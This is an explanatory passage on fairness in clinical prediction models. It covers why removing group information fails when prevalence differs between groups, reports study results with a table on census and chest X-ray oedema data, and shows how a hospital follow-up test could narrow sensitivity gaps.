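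Some developers try to make a model fair by training it so that nobody can tell a patient's group from its internal features. By the same arithmetic, this can fail when prevalence differs between groups. If the features have the same distribution in every group, the model will flag the same share of each group. If prevalence is 20% in one group and 5% in the other, that share can't match both, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points.

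Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive cases from the lower-prevalence group to widen the difference in prevalence. The table compares ordinary training with two ways of removing group information, either across all people or only among people with the same outcome. Adult is a US census dataset for predicting income, and the X-ray task is to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

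| Dataset and training | AUC | Gap in error rates | Gap in PPV | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Adult, removed across all people | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Adult, removed within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Oedema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, removed across all people | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
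| Oedema, removed within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On the census data, removing group information across all people widened every gap in the table and lowered AUC by ten points. On X-rays, it halved the gap in error rates for both tasks, oedema and an enlarged heart. The claim that this kind of training creates new gaps in error rates holds for four of the five tabular datasets but not for the images. Calibration got worse on all five tabular datasets and both X-ray tasks. A doctor who used the altered oedema model would see risks that were wrong by different amounts for men and women, a problem the ordinary model hardly had.

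None of the methods removed the information completely. A separate classifier could still guess a patient's sex from the altered X-ray features, with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits partly because their methods had not removed the information. They recommend keeping only as much of it as accurate prediction needs.

If a model already makes the best possible use of its inputs, the hospital can still change how it follows up on the model's predictions. In the covariate shift example, unflagged patients have a risk of 5.9% in both groups. Suppose the hospital offers all of them a second test that detects 75% of the cases the model missed. It would find 45 more cases in group A and 60 more in group B. Sensitivity would rise from 80% to 95% in group A and from 47% to 87% in group B, shrinking the gap from 33 percentage points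 to 8. The hospital would not need to change the scores or use a separate rule for either group.
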